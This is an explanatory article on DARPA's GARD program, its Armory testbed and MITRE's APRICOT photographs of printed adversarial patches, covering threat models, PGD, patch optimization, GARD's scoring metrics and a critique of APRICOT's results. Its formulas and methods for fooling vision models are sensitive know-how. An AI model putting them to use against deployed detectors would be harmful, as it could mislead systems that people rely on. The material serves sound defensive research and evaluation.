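# DARPA GARD, Armory and APRICOT: testing AI defenses against realistic attacks

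## Adversarial attacks and the limits of small-perturbation tests

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with the aim of defending machine-learning systems against people who try to fool them. GARD's researchers produced Armory, a software testbed for running attacks against defenses and scoring the results, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patterns that mislead object detectors. DARPA later started a second program, SABER, to examine such attacks under conditions closer to a battlefield. Before GARD, most researchers measured robustness by changing the pixels of an image by tiny amounts. GARD's tests grew out of a dispute over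 how relevant that measurement is to security.

Most of the tests concern two kinds of vision model. An image classifier takes a picture, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers, and outputs a score for every label on a fixed list, such as 0.91 for "stop sign" and 0.04 for "speed limit sign". The label with the highest score is its answer for the whole picture. An object detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so one street photograph may yield three cars, two people and a traffic light. A detector can therefore fail in more ways: it can mislabel an object, miss it, put the box in the wrong place, or report an object where there is none.

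An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Interest in adversarial examples grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly.

### The norm-bounded threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the one that came to dominate research, the attacker receives a picture x with correct label y and may add a change d, with one number for each pixel value. The attacker's problem is to

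maximize L(x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

L is the model's loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower score. The norm ‖d‖ measures the total size of the change, and ε is the limit on it, so the change is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Several norms are in use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

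Digital images commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, which is common for small photographs, lets an attacker change each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Suppose four pixels have the values 120, 64, 200 and 33, and the loss rises when the first and last get brighter and the middle two get darker. The attacker changes them by +8, −8, −8 and +8, to 128, 56, 192 and 41. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 8 steps and its ℓ2 norm is 16.

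Four such changes do little harm, but a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the whole phenomenon to this accumulation. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m, the worst change shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With an average weight of 0.01 per brightness step, the four pixels above shift the sum by 0.32, and all 3,072 values shift it by about 246. Random noise of the same size does far less because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

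Goodfellow and colleagues made the whole change in a single step. The standard attack since then has been projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

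Adversarial training runs PGD against the current model at each training step, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Training thus minimizes the average of the worst losses the attack can find. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack at 8/255.

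### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, so using it directly on a model requires a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just a label. In a transfer attack, the attacker sees neither the model's internals nor its outputs, and instead builds an adversarial example against a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the real one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks, against 46% under white-box ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), a study of ballot-reading software, reports that transfer attacks built with PGD were generally ineffective, and that how robust the same classifiers appeared depended greatly on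 the black-box threat model used.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must beat. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard such attacks as the most important part of any evaluation, following the principle from cryptography that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. Their typical example of what goes wrong without adaptive attacks is gradient masking. A defense distorts the model's gradients and PGD stalls, so the defense looks strong even though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can recover the gradients by querying the model or switching to another loss function. Such failures were common, and by mid-2018 three papers had together shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than first reported.

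### The argument over realism

The small-perturbation threat model is convenient because it defines exactly which changes an attacker may make. A model whose loss stays low on all of those changes resists every permitted attack, including attacks that nobody has invented. Researchers can also compare defenses by using the same images and the same ε. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models this way with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

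Limiting the size of a perturbation also makes proofs possible. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a model locally robust at an image if no change within ε alters its label. A certifier proves this for a given image. The share of test images that a model both labels correctly and has certified is an estimated lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker limited to ε. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. In tests reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one defended model scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, on the same images with the same ε. Proof takes a lot of computation, however. Mangal and colleagues cite methods for already trained networks that could take five minutes per image and still settled at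 most 80% of cases on a small network.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticized the small-perturbation rules without disputing the mathematics. They objected that well over fifty papers had justified the rules by appeal to security, but hardly any had described an attacker who would be bound by them. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker must start from a picture that someone else has chosen and must make a change no human can detect, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or add a border, because the viewers are knowingly taking part. A spammer writes the message from scratch and has no starting picture.

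The best-known example, which DARPA also used to announce GARD, is a stop sign that researchers altered so that a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. But an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

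Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the "test set attack," in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Any defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes this attack easier, and adversarial training usually does. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, but when Bunzel compared defended and undefended models of the same or similar design, the defended ones were less accurate on this benchmark by an average of 7.59 percentage points.

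Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed on this point in the paper itself. He thought that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

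The norm itself is a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had then broken within the ℓ∞ limit it was designed to withstand. When they changed only background pixels away from the strokes, leaving every digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without access to the model's internals, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

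Defenders of the small-perturbation test conceded much of this. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, called the threat model "highly limited" but argued that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, and so should not be called robust. Mangal and colleagues later similarly defended the test as a "minimal requirement". They added that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and that using a second neural network to judge this only gives the attacker another network to fool.

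How far the reply holds depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads image files can make every change the norm-bounded attacker can, and many more, so a model that fails the small-perturbation test also fails against them. But someone who places an object in front of a camera does not directly control any pixels. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling the norm-bounded model too strong because it assumes complete control over the input, as well as too weak. A model that fails the test could therefore still withstand printed objects. The MNIST experiment also shows that a model can be easy to fool even if it passes. DARPA sided with the critics, and its web page for the program, *GARD*, faulted existing evaluations for "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security".

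### Visible patches and poisoned data

GARD's evaluators adopted two further threat models. One was the adversarial patch, a visible pattern optimized to mislead a model. The patch is confined to one region of a scene or image but can look like anything within that region. It must still work after printing, and at distances, angles and lighting that the attacker does not control. This is difficult because adversarial examples made by ordinary methods often stop working after minor transformations of this sort.

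Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem with Expectation over Transformation, which optimizes a pattern over many simulated views at once. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write the objective for a patch aimed at a detector as

p̂ = arg min over p of E [ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ], with x drawn from X and t drawn from T.

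Here p is the patch, a grid of color values the attacker chooses, and x is a background photograph drawn at random from a collection X. The transformation t, drawn at random from a set T, sets the patch's position, size and rotation, so t(x, p) is the photograph with the patch pasted in. The detector f turns this image into boxes and labels. The attacker wants the label y′, such as "person" on an empty pavement, and L measures how far the detector's output is from it. E is the average over all the random draws, and "arg min" selects the patch p̂ with the lowest average. In practice, the attacker samples new transformations at each step, computes the gradient through them, and adjusts the patch slightly.

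This formula has a minimum where the norm-bounded formula had a maximum because the attack is targeted. The attacker wants one particular error, so they lower the loss for that wrong label. In an untargeted attack, any error is enough.

Athalye and colleagues tried the method on physical objects, with a penalty to limit how visible the change was. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimized for the label "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labeled 82% of the photographs "rifle", 16% as something else wrong, and 2% correctly as a turtle. For a baseball optimized for "espresso", the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The method's simulated views only approximate real ones, and making the attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible change to the object. The method is also used in adaptive attacks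 on defenses that randomly transform their inputs, and the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it for both purposes.

To score an object detector, evaluators first need a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. They use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted box and the object's true box, divided by the total area the two cover together. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, which gives 0.33. A common threshold for a match is 0.5, so this prediction would count as a miss.

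Mean average precision (mAP) builds on that rule. For each category of object, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, recording what share of the detections so far are correct (precision) and what share of the real objects they have found (recall). The category's average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of these values over all categories, from 0 to 1. mAP can understate an attack. If a patch hides every person from the detector in a ten-category test and affects nothing else, mAP falls by at most 0.1. A hallucinated object does not lower mAP at all if its confidence is below that of every correct detection in its category. It therefore helps to also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker intended.

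The other threat model was poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden response that occurs only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an input. A defense against one threat does not necessarily protect against the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adversarial training may harden a classifier against altered inputs without detecting a backdoor in its training set.

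## What GARD asked for and how it measured success

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) is the program's solicitation, which describes what the agency would fund and how it would judge research teams' work. DARPA posted it on February 12, 2019, and accepted proposals until April 11.

DARPA began by complaining that every new defense had provoked attacks that got around it, and that attackers needed to know less and less about their target. Researchers were growing pessimistic, and some recent theory suggested that adversarial attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable. DARPA considered adversarial training promising, but it was slow and protected a model only under the one metric, or norm, that its designers had picked in advance. Gilmer and colleagues had demonstrated the second weakness the year before.

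Most other defenses were even narrower, working only against particular attacks. DARPA refused to fund more such research and asked for defenses against "entire threat scenario classes".

GARD's three objectives were a theory of what makes a model vulnerable or defensible, defense algorithms general enough for broad categories of attack, and a framework for evaluating those defenses in realistic scenarios with large datasets. The framework had to show which defense works best in a particular situation with the resources available, so DARPA was not looking for a single ranking of the kind RobustBench publishes.

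In GARD, a scenario is a task, a dataset, a threat model and a set of metrics that evaluators use together. One scenario might be to find vehicles in street photographs while an attacker, who can query the detector but not inspect it, places a printed patch in view. The factors DARPA wanted scenarios to combine included whether the attacker corrupts the training data or the inputs, how much the attacker knows, and how much computing power each side has. DARPA thought earlier research had neglected transfer attacks (which it called "blind" attacks), which still work when the defender hides the model. It also gave priority to physical attacks, because a defense that protects only data already inside the system cannot stop someone from putting a sticker on a street sign.

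In DARPA's launch announcement, Hava Siegelmann, then the program manager, compared the defense she wanted to the immune system, which identifies an attack, defeats it and remembers it. Under the solicitation, teams could borrow ideas from biology, but DARPA would score them only on how well they defended AI systems.

### Who built the defenses and who tested them

DARPA kept the people who built defenses apart from the people who tested them. It planned several awards for teams working on theory and defenses, and one for a team to build the testbed. An organization could apply for both kinds of work but could not win both, a rule DARPA said was meant to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. A Government Evaluator, recruited separately by DARPA, would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations.

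The testbed team would also supply the attacks and implement the baseline defenses, which are existing defenses that evaluators compare new ones against. This removed the temptation for defense teams to make their own work look better by implementing a weak baseline. The separation was not complete, because defense teams could join the discussion about which scenarios to use, and DARPA promised them ample notice before each evaluation.

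In April 2020, the news site Protocol reported that DARPA had selected 17 organizations for GARD. They included Johns Hopkins University, MIT, Carnegie Mellon University, SRI International and IBM's Almaden Research Center, according to an excerpt of the story in Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program*.

Intel was the prime contractor for one defense team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. In the first phase, they planned to improve object detection in images and video through "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". Roughly, real objects have plausible sizes and positions, persist from one video frame to the next, and appear near things that usually accompany them. A patch may cause a detector to report something that breaks these patterns. Georgia Tech (2020) announced that the approach would flag any attack that did not satisfy its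 complex rules. An adaptive attacker who knows the rules could still optimize a patch to satisfy them. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech later published the code for their defenses in a repository they maintained for their GARD submissions.

DARPA (2021) credits five organizations with the testing tools that GARD released to the public:

- Two Six Technologies, a national security contractor, built Armory. It later released a successor, *Armory-library*, for general use.
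- MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, produced APRICOT along with other datasets and scenarios for Armory. Devising scenarios was the job that the solicitation had reserved for the Government Evaluator.
- IBM contributed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which predated GARD. Armory draws on it for attacks, and GARD's researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it.
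- Google Research made a self-study collection of "test dummies", which are defenses with known flaws. Each represents a common idea, and researchers can practice on it by finding out why it fails.
- The University of Chicago also contributed, though DARPA does not specify which tool it worked on.

The self-study collection addressed a problem DARPA had seen repeatedly. Researchers expected a defense to work across a range of attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it.

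### Three phases in 48 months

DARPA planned a 12-month first phase followed by two 18-month phases, and told applicants to assume a start date of December 1, 2019. The main evaluations would come toward the end of each phase, with less formal ones in between.

In phase 1, each defense had to handle one sensor. Every team worked on still images, using datasets at least as large as ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Each team also chose audio, video or both, and chose to defend against poisoned training data, altered inputs or both. One audio task was to identify which of 20 people with the same language and accent was speaking.

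Phase 2 added multiple cameras and microphones, black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, and backdoors. Phase 3 added mixed sensors, such as video with sound, and white-box attacks. It also introduced defenses that respond to what is happening, for instance by collecting more data. With each phase, the attacker knew more and DARPA expected the defenses to score higher.

DARPA committed to at least one physical-world evaluation in each phase, or at least three over four years. The rest could use digital images or virtual simulations, which DARPA saw as steps toward physical tests. DARPA also wrote in the solicitation that "many" scenarios would feature physical inputs, but the minimum of one evaluation per phase was the only firm requirement for physical testing.

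GARD's budget was modest. In its March 2019 budget request, DARPA listed $6.1 million for the program in fiscal 2019 and asked for $17.2 million for fiscal 2020. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA requested $10 million for fiscal 2024, when it planned to wind the program down, and no money for fiscal 2025.

### The two main metrics

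DARPA compared each new defense with two reference points, which were the same system when nobody is attacking it and the attacked system with an existing defense. The calculation uses four accuracies:

- N is accuracy with no attack and no defense.
- P is accuracy under attack with no defense.
- M is accuracy under attack with the new defense.
- B is accuracy under attack with the baseline defense.

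The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the same gain by the baseline's gain:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an undefended classifier labels 90% of images correctly, and an attack lowers this to 10%. The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 60%. The attack removed 80 percentage points and the new defense recovered 50 of them, so its DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The baseline recovered 20 points, so the DIBD is 50/20, or 2.5. A DFOM of 1 means the defense restored all the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 1 means it recovered more than the baseline did.

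DARPA also listed a simpler measure, N − M, which is the accuracy still lost with the defense in place. It warned that people could game this measure by using a weak attack. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88%, a useless defense has a loss of just 2 points, which looks excellent. The defense's DFOM is 0 because it recovered none of the lost accuracy.

Weak attacks can still inflate the DFOM, though. PGD works well for measuring P, because the evaluator attacks an undefended model. But to measure M, the evaluator attacks a defended model, and if the defense masks its gradients, M comes out too high and raises both scores. In the example, an adaptive attack that lowered M from 60% to 15% would cut the same defense's DFOM from 0.625 to 0.06.

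Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, which many defenses reduce. A high DFOM target limits this loss indirectly. To score above 0.95 in the example, the defended model must be more than 86% accurate under attack. A model is normally at least as accurate without an attack, so the defense can't lower accuracy on unaltered inputs by 4 points or more. A defense that lowered it by 7.59 points, the average Bunzel found on CIFAR-10, would miss the target even if the attack had no further effect.

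### What the targets required

DARPA set two targets for each phase. The table also gives the largest share of the lost accuracy that the baseline could restore while both targets could still be met.

| Phase | Image targets (DFOM / DIBD) | Baseline must restore less than | Sound and video targets (DFOM / DIBD) | Baseline must restore less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% | 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% |
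| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 50% | 0.7 / 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 33% | 0.95 / 100 | 1% |

These limits follow from the definitions. DFOM divided by DIBD is (B − P)/(N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline restores. In the example, this share is 20/80, or 0.25. A defense normally cannot restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so DFOM is at most 1 and DIBD is at most 1 divided by the baseline's share. DIBD can therefore exceed 3 only if the baseline restores less than a third of the lost accuracy.

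If the baseline in the example reached 50% instead of 30%, it would restore half of the lost accuracy. A perfect new defense, with 90% accuracy under attack, would then have a DFOM of 1 but a DIBD of only 80/40, or 2. It would miss the final image target of 3 because the existing defense was already fairly good.

DARPA's example of a baseline was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. If an attack cuts an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95% to zero and the adversarially trained model keeps its 46%, the baseline restores about 48% of the lost accuracy, and no new defense can achieve a DIBD above roughly 2.1. The final image target therefore made sense only for scenarios where adversarial training did considerably worse, for example because the attacker used a patch instead of small pixel changes.

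For sound and video, the final DIBD target of 100 could be met only if the baseline hardly worked. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 recordings, an attack causes 800 new errors and the new defense corrects 780 of them, for a DFOM of 0.975. If the baseline corrects 4 errors, the DIBD is 195 and the defense passes, but if the baseline corrects 8, the DIBD is 97.5 and the same defense fails. If the baseline corrects none, the DIBD is undefined. When the baseline is this weak, the score mostly reflects the few errors it happens to correct.

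DARPA did not explain why it chose such high figures for sound and video. It probably expected very weak baselines, because few researchers had worked on these inputs. It wrote that the literature contained no physical audio attacks or defenses, and that most video tools applied still-image methods frame by frame.

DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios. It argued that some scenarios are harder to defend than others, and that a consistent baseline accounts for the difference. This argument has some merit, since a DFOM of 0.4 may be a real achievement where every earlier defense has failed. But the highest possible DIBD also varies between scenarios. A DIBD of 2 means a perfect defense if the baseline restores half of the loss, but if the baseline restores 5%, it means that 90% of the loss remains. Readers can therefore learn little about how safe a system is from its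 DIBD alone, and need the DFOM or the underlying accuracies as well.

The rule for passing was also unclear. Scores vary with the inputs in a test, so DARPA asked for histograms of results from random samples and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of them. If a team ran 100 samples, this could mean that 90 had to reach the target or that only 10 did. DARPA probably meant 90, because a defense that misses its target nine times out of ten guarantees very little, but the literal wording fits 10 better.

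Besides the two ratios, evaluators would consider how many queries or poisoned samples an attack needed, how often a detection system raised false alarms or missed attacks, and how much time, computing power and energy a defense used. A defense that exceeded its targets could still need too many resources to be practical.

### What the program left out

GARD used only published attacks. Defense teams could not invent new ones to advance their research, but the testbed team would add attacks that other researchers published during the program. The testbed team could also adapt a published attack to a scenario, for example by making it work in the physical world or without access to the model's internals. DARPA did not mention adapting an attack to a particular defense, which Carlini and colleagues considered most important in an evaluation. A defense based on a new idea might therefore face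 only attacks that predated the idea, unless the evaluators interpreted their instructions broadly.

DARPA also ruled out attacks on military or other government systems and the use of military datasets. Scenarios would vary general factors that affect the robustness of real systems, rather than imitate any specific system the Department of Defense operates. Teams could add another type of sensor, such as infrared or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but sensors specific to the military were not a focus.

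The stated reason was that GARD was "a basic research program" studying machine learning "under general adversarial assumptions", and DARPA did pay for it from its basic research account. The choice also made it easier to share results. DARPA expected not to restrict publication, but reserved the right to restrict it if research was likely to disclose the performance of military systems. Bruce Draper, who had taken over as program manager by 2021, compared GARD's openness to that of cryptography, where letting outsiders try to break systems has improved them.

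DARPA also excluded general cybersecurity because it wanted to study weaknesses in the model itself. The program therefore did not cover an intruder who steals a password and switches off a detector. It also did not cover attacks that extract private training data from a model. DARPA left out general resistance to noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Teams could detect attacks as part of a defense, but DARPA would not fund methods that only detected them, because spotting an altered input does not fully solve the problem.

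The military exclusions fit poorly with DARPA's stated reason for funding GARD. In the 2019 budget request, DARPA called the program's techniques "essential if the DoD is to rely on ML systems in contested environments", but the solicitation did not require anyone to test a defense on data from such an environment. DARPA left that step to other work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, based on an interview with Draper, reports that a related program would address the military more specifically.

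## APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

The solicitation required a physical-world evaluation in every phase of GARD, but physical tests are slow to set up and hard for another team to repeat. Braunegg and colleagues at MITRE therefore published APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged in COnText), a set of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches. Anyone can run a detector on the same photographs and compare results. Earlier researchers had mostly tested physical attacks digitally or in laboratory-like conditions.

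### Making the patches and taking the photographs

The patches target three object detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of labeled photographs of everyday scenes. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels them, while SSD and RetinaNet predict boxes and labels in a single pass. For each detector, Braunegg and colleagues made a round patch and a square patch for each of ten COCO categories (apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase), for a total of 60 patches.

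APRICOT adapted ShapeShifter, an existing method for making stop signs that detectors mislabel. It dropped ShapeShifter's limits on shape and color, and optimized each patch over simulated views, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, with random COCO photographs as backgrounds. The views covered every rotation and sizes from 5% to 50% of the image, but not shear, the slant a flat card shows when seen from the side.

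The team printed the patches 10 inches wide on matte cardstock. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in summer 2019. The team gave each volunteer three randomly chosen patches and instructed them to photograph these in at least five public places, from varied distances and angles. Every photograph contains one patch, which generally fills about 2% of the picture, or about a seventh of its width if both are square.

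The 20 volunteers had three patches each, which accounts for all 60 patches, so each patch apparently had only one photographer, who took between 10 and 42 pictures of it. The 1,011 photographs are therefore not fully independent. A patch may have done badly just because its photographer stood far away.

Three people judged the viewing angle of each patch by eye, and all three agreed on about 70% of the photographs. By the most common answer, 39.1% of the patches were nearly head-on (within 5 degrees), 59.5% were at 5 to 45 degrees, and 1.5% were at a steeper angle. The card was visibly bent in about a quarter of the pictures. The team assigned 138 photographs of six patches to a development set and the other 873, taken by different photographers, to a test set.

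### Reporting an object that is not there

An APRICOT patch is meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes or swerves because it mistakes a patch on the road for another car. However, none of APRICOT's ten object categories is a vehicle.

Other patches do the opposite and hide a real object. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes printed patches that hide a person from a detector. Evaluators score a hiding attack by counting the real objects that the detector misses. When a patch is meant to create a false object, they have to decide which detections the patch caused.

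Braunegg and colleagues call such a report a fooling event and count one when a predicted box meets three conditions:

- Its intersection over union with the patch's true box is at least 0.10.
- The detector's confidence is above 0.30, the default threshold in the software library that supplied the detectors.
- The box is no more than twice as large as the patch's box.

The event is targeted if the label is also the one the patch was designed to produce. The success rate is the share of patches, one per photograph, that cause at least one such event.

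The overlap rule is lenient. A 32-by-32-pixel detection inside a 100-by-100-pixel patch box is enough, because it covers just over a tenth of the box's area. The team wanted to count the many small boxes that patches often produce. They found that raising the threshold to 0.50 lowered the rates only slightly.

The size rule excludes large real objects, such as a bench with a patch lying on it, but not a real bottle that partly overlaps the patch. The team needed this rough rule because the photographs originally had no labels for ordinary objects. Braunegg and colleagues now include these labels in the dataset they distribute, so researchers can check for real objects directly.

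### How much the patches lost in the physical world

For comparison, the team pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO pictures, covering 5% to 25% of the image. The table gives success rates for white-box attacks, in which each detector was tested on the patches made for it. The middle column of figures, recalculated from the published results, averages the digital rates for small, medium and large patches in the proportions found in the photographs.

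| Detector | Errors counted | Digital | Digital, weighted to match photograph sizes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Targeted | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | Any | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| SSD | Targeted | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SSD | Any | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| RetinaNet | Targeted | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| RetinaNet | Any | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Targeted success fell steeply for every detector, and Braunegg and colleagues concluded that fooling detectors "in the wild" is challenging. But the patches tended to be much smaller in the photographs, filling less than 10% of the picture in 94% of them, compared with 34% of the digital images. Even in the digital images, small patches rarely produced their target label.

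Weighting the sizes to match removes most of the fall in targeted success. Printed patches did as well as digital ones against SSD, worse against RetinaNet and better against Faster R-CNN. The paper does not explain the Faster R-CNN result, which could come from the photographers or the sharper pictures.

The rate of errors of any kind still fell by about half or more. Patch size may explain part of that drop too, because even the smallest digital patches covered 5% of the image, while a typical photographed patch covered 2%. It is therefore unclear from these figures how much of the drop came from printing, lighting and cameras, and how much came from distance.

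Larger printed patches succeeded much more often. In the white-box tests, patches that filled at least a tenth of the picture produced their target label in about 34 of 64 photographs (53%), compared with about 6% of 947 for smaller patches. Both figures are calculated from rounded rates. For Faster R-CNN, all 11 of the larger patches succeeded. These samples are small, and several of the pictures may show the same patch, but the overall averages may understate the risk when an attacker can place a patch near the camera.

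There is less evidence on the effect of angle. Faster R-CNN gave the target label to 21% of the patches made to attack it when they were seen head-on, 16% at a moderate angle and none of the nine at a steep angle. The other two detectors responded about equally to head-on and moderately angled patches. The paper also reports that steeply angled patches most often caused errors of any kind. Across the three white-box tests, that finding is based on 15 photographs, 10 of which produced an error.

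The results for some of the smallest groups are unusable. For two photographs of large patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested on RetinaNet, the paper lists a targeted rate of 1.0 but a rate of 0 for any error. Every targeted event is also an error, so one of these figures must be a misprint.

### Whether the patterns caused the errors

The team also tested every printed patch on the two detectors it was not made for. These tests, which the paper calls black-box, are transfer attacks, since nobody queried those two detectors to design the patch. Each cell below gives the targeted rate, then the rate for any error.

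| Patches made for | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.34 |
| SSD | 0.14 / 0.39 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.29 |

Targeted success transferred inconsistently between detectors. SSD's patches worked better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD itself, while RetinaNet's patches almost never worked on Faster R-CNN. The difference between 17% and 1% in the first column is good evidence that the optimized patterns matter. Both groups of patches had the same ten targets, two shapes and printed size, so a round card's resemblance to a clock cannot explain the difference.

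The rates for errors of any kind, by contrast, depend on the detector being tested but hardly at all on the detector for which the patch was made. RetinaNet made slightly fewer errors on its own patches than on the others. The patches may share a general ability to confuse detectors, or detectors may tend to report something when an image contains a bright, patterned card.

The labels support the second explanation. In the digital tests, detectors often labeled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut". In the photographs, they also labeled round patches as umbrellas, frisbees and sports balls, and square ones as televisions, handbags and books. COCO has no category for a decorated piece of card, so a detector that reports one has to label it as something else. A detector can mistake a colorful disk for a frisbee without any attack.

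Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph printed ordinary pictures or blank cards of the same shape in the same places, which would have been the obvious way to settle this question. They noticed that some patches contain areas resembling their target, such as apple-like patterns in a patch aimed at "apple". They argued that such a patch can still be adversarial if a detector responds to it more strongly than to a real apple, but they did not test a printed photograph of an apple.

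Other researchers had already used such controls. In digital tests, *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) compared a patch designed to make classifiers label images "toaster" with an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested printed posters meant to hide the person holding them against controls that included a white poster, a painting by Seurat and the best adversarial pattern held upside down. The upside-down pattern performed poorly, so the effect depended on the particular pattern and its orientation, not just on a busy texture.

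*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) later unintentionally provided something close to the missing control. It ran APRICOT's 873 test photographs through another software library's versions of the three detectors and compared defenses, one of which finds suspected patches and fills them with black pixels. With this defense, Faster R-CNN's targeted rate fell from 0.171 to 0.037, so the defense was evidently covering most of the patterns that worked. The detector's rate for any error fell much less, from 0.589 to 0.431, and SSD's rose from 0.315 to 0.437.

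Ma and colleagues also noticed that detectors reported objects in regions that another defense had blacked out. This is an imperfect control, since a defense may cover only part of a patch or the wrong area, but it shows that a plain dark shape is often enough to cause a false detection. The targeted rates are therefore a better measure of APRICOT's attacks than the rates for any error, which probably overstate how well the attacks work.

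### Training a detector to find patches

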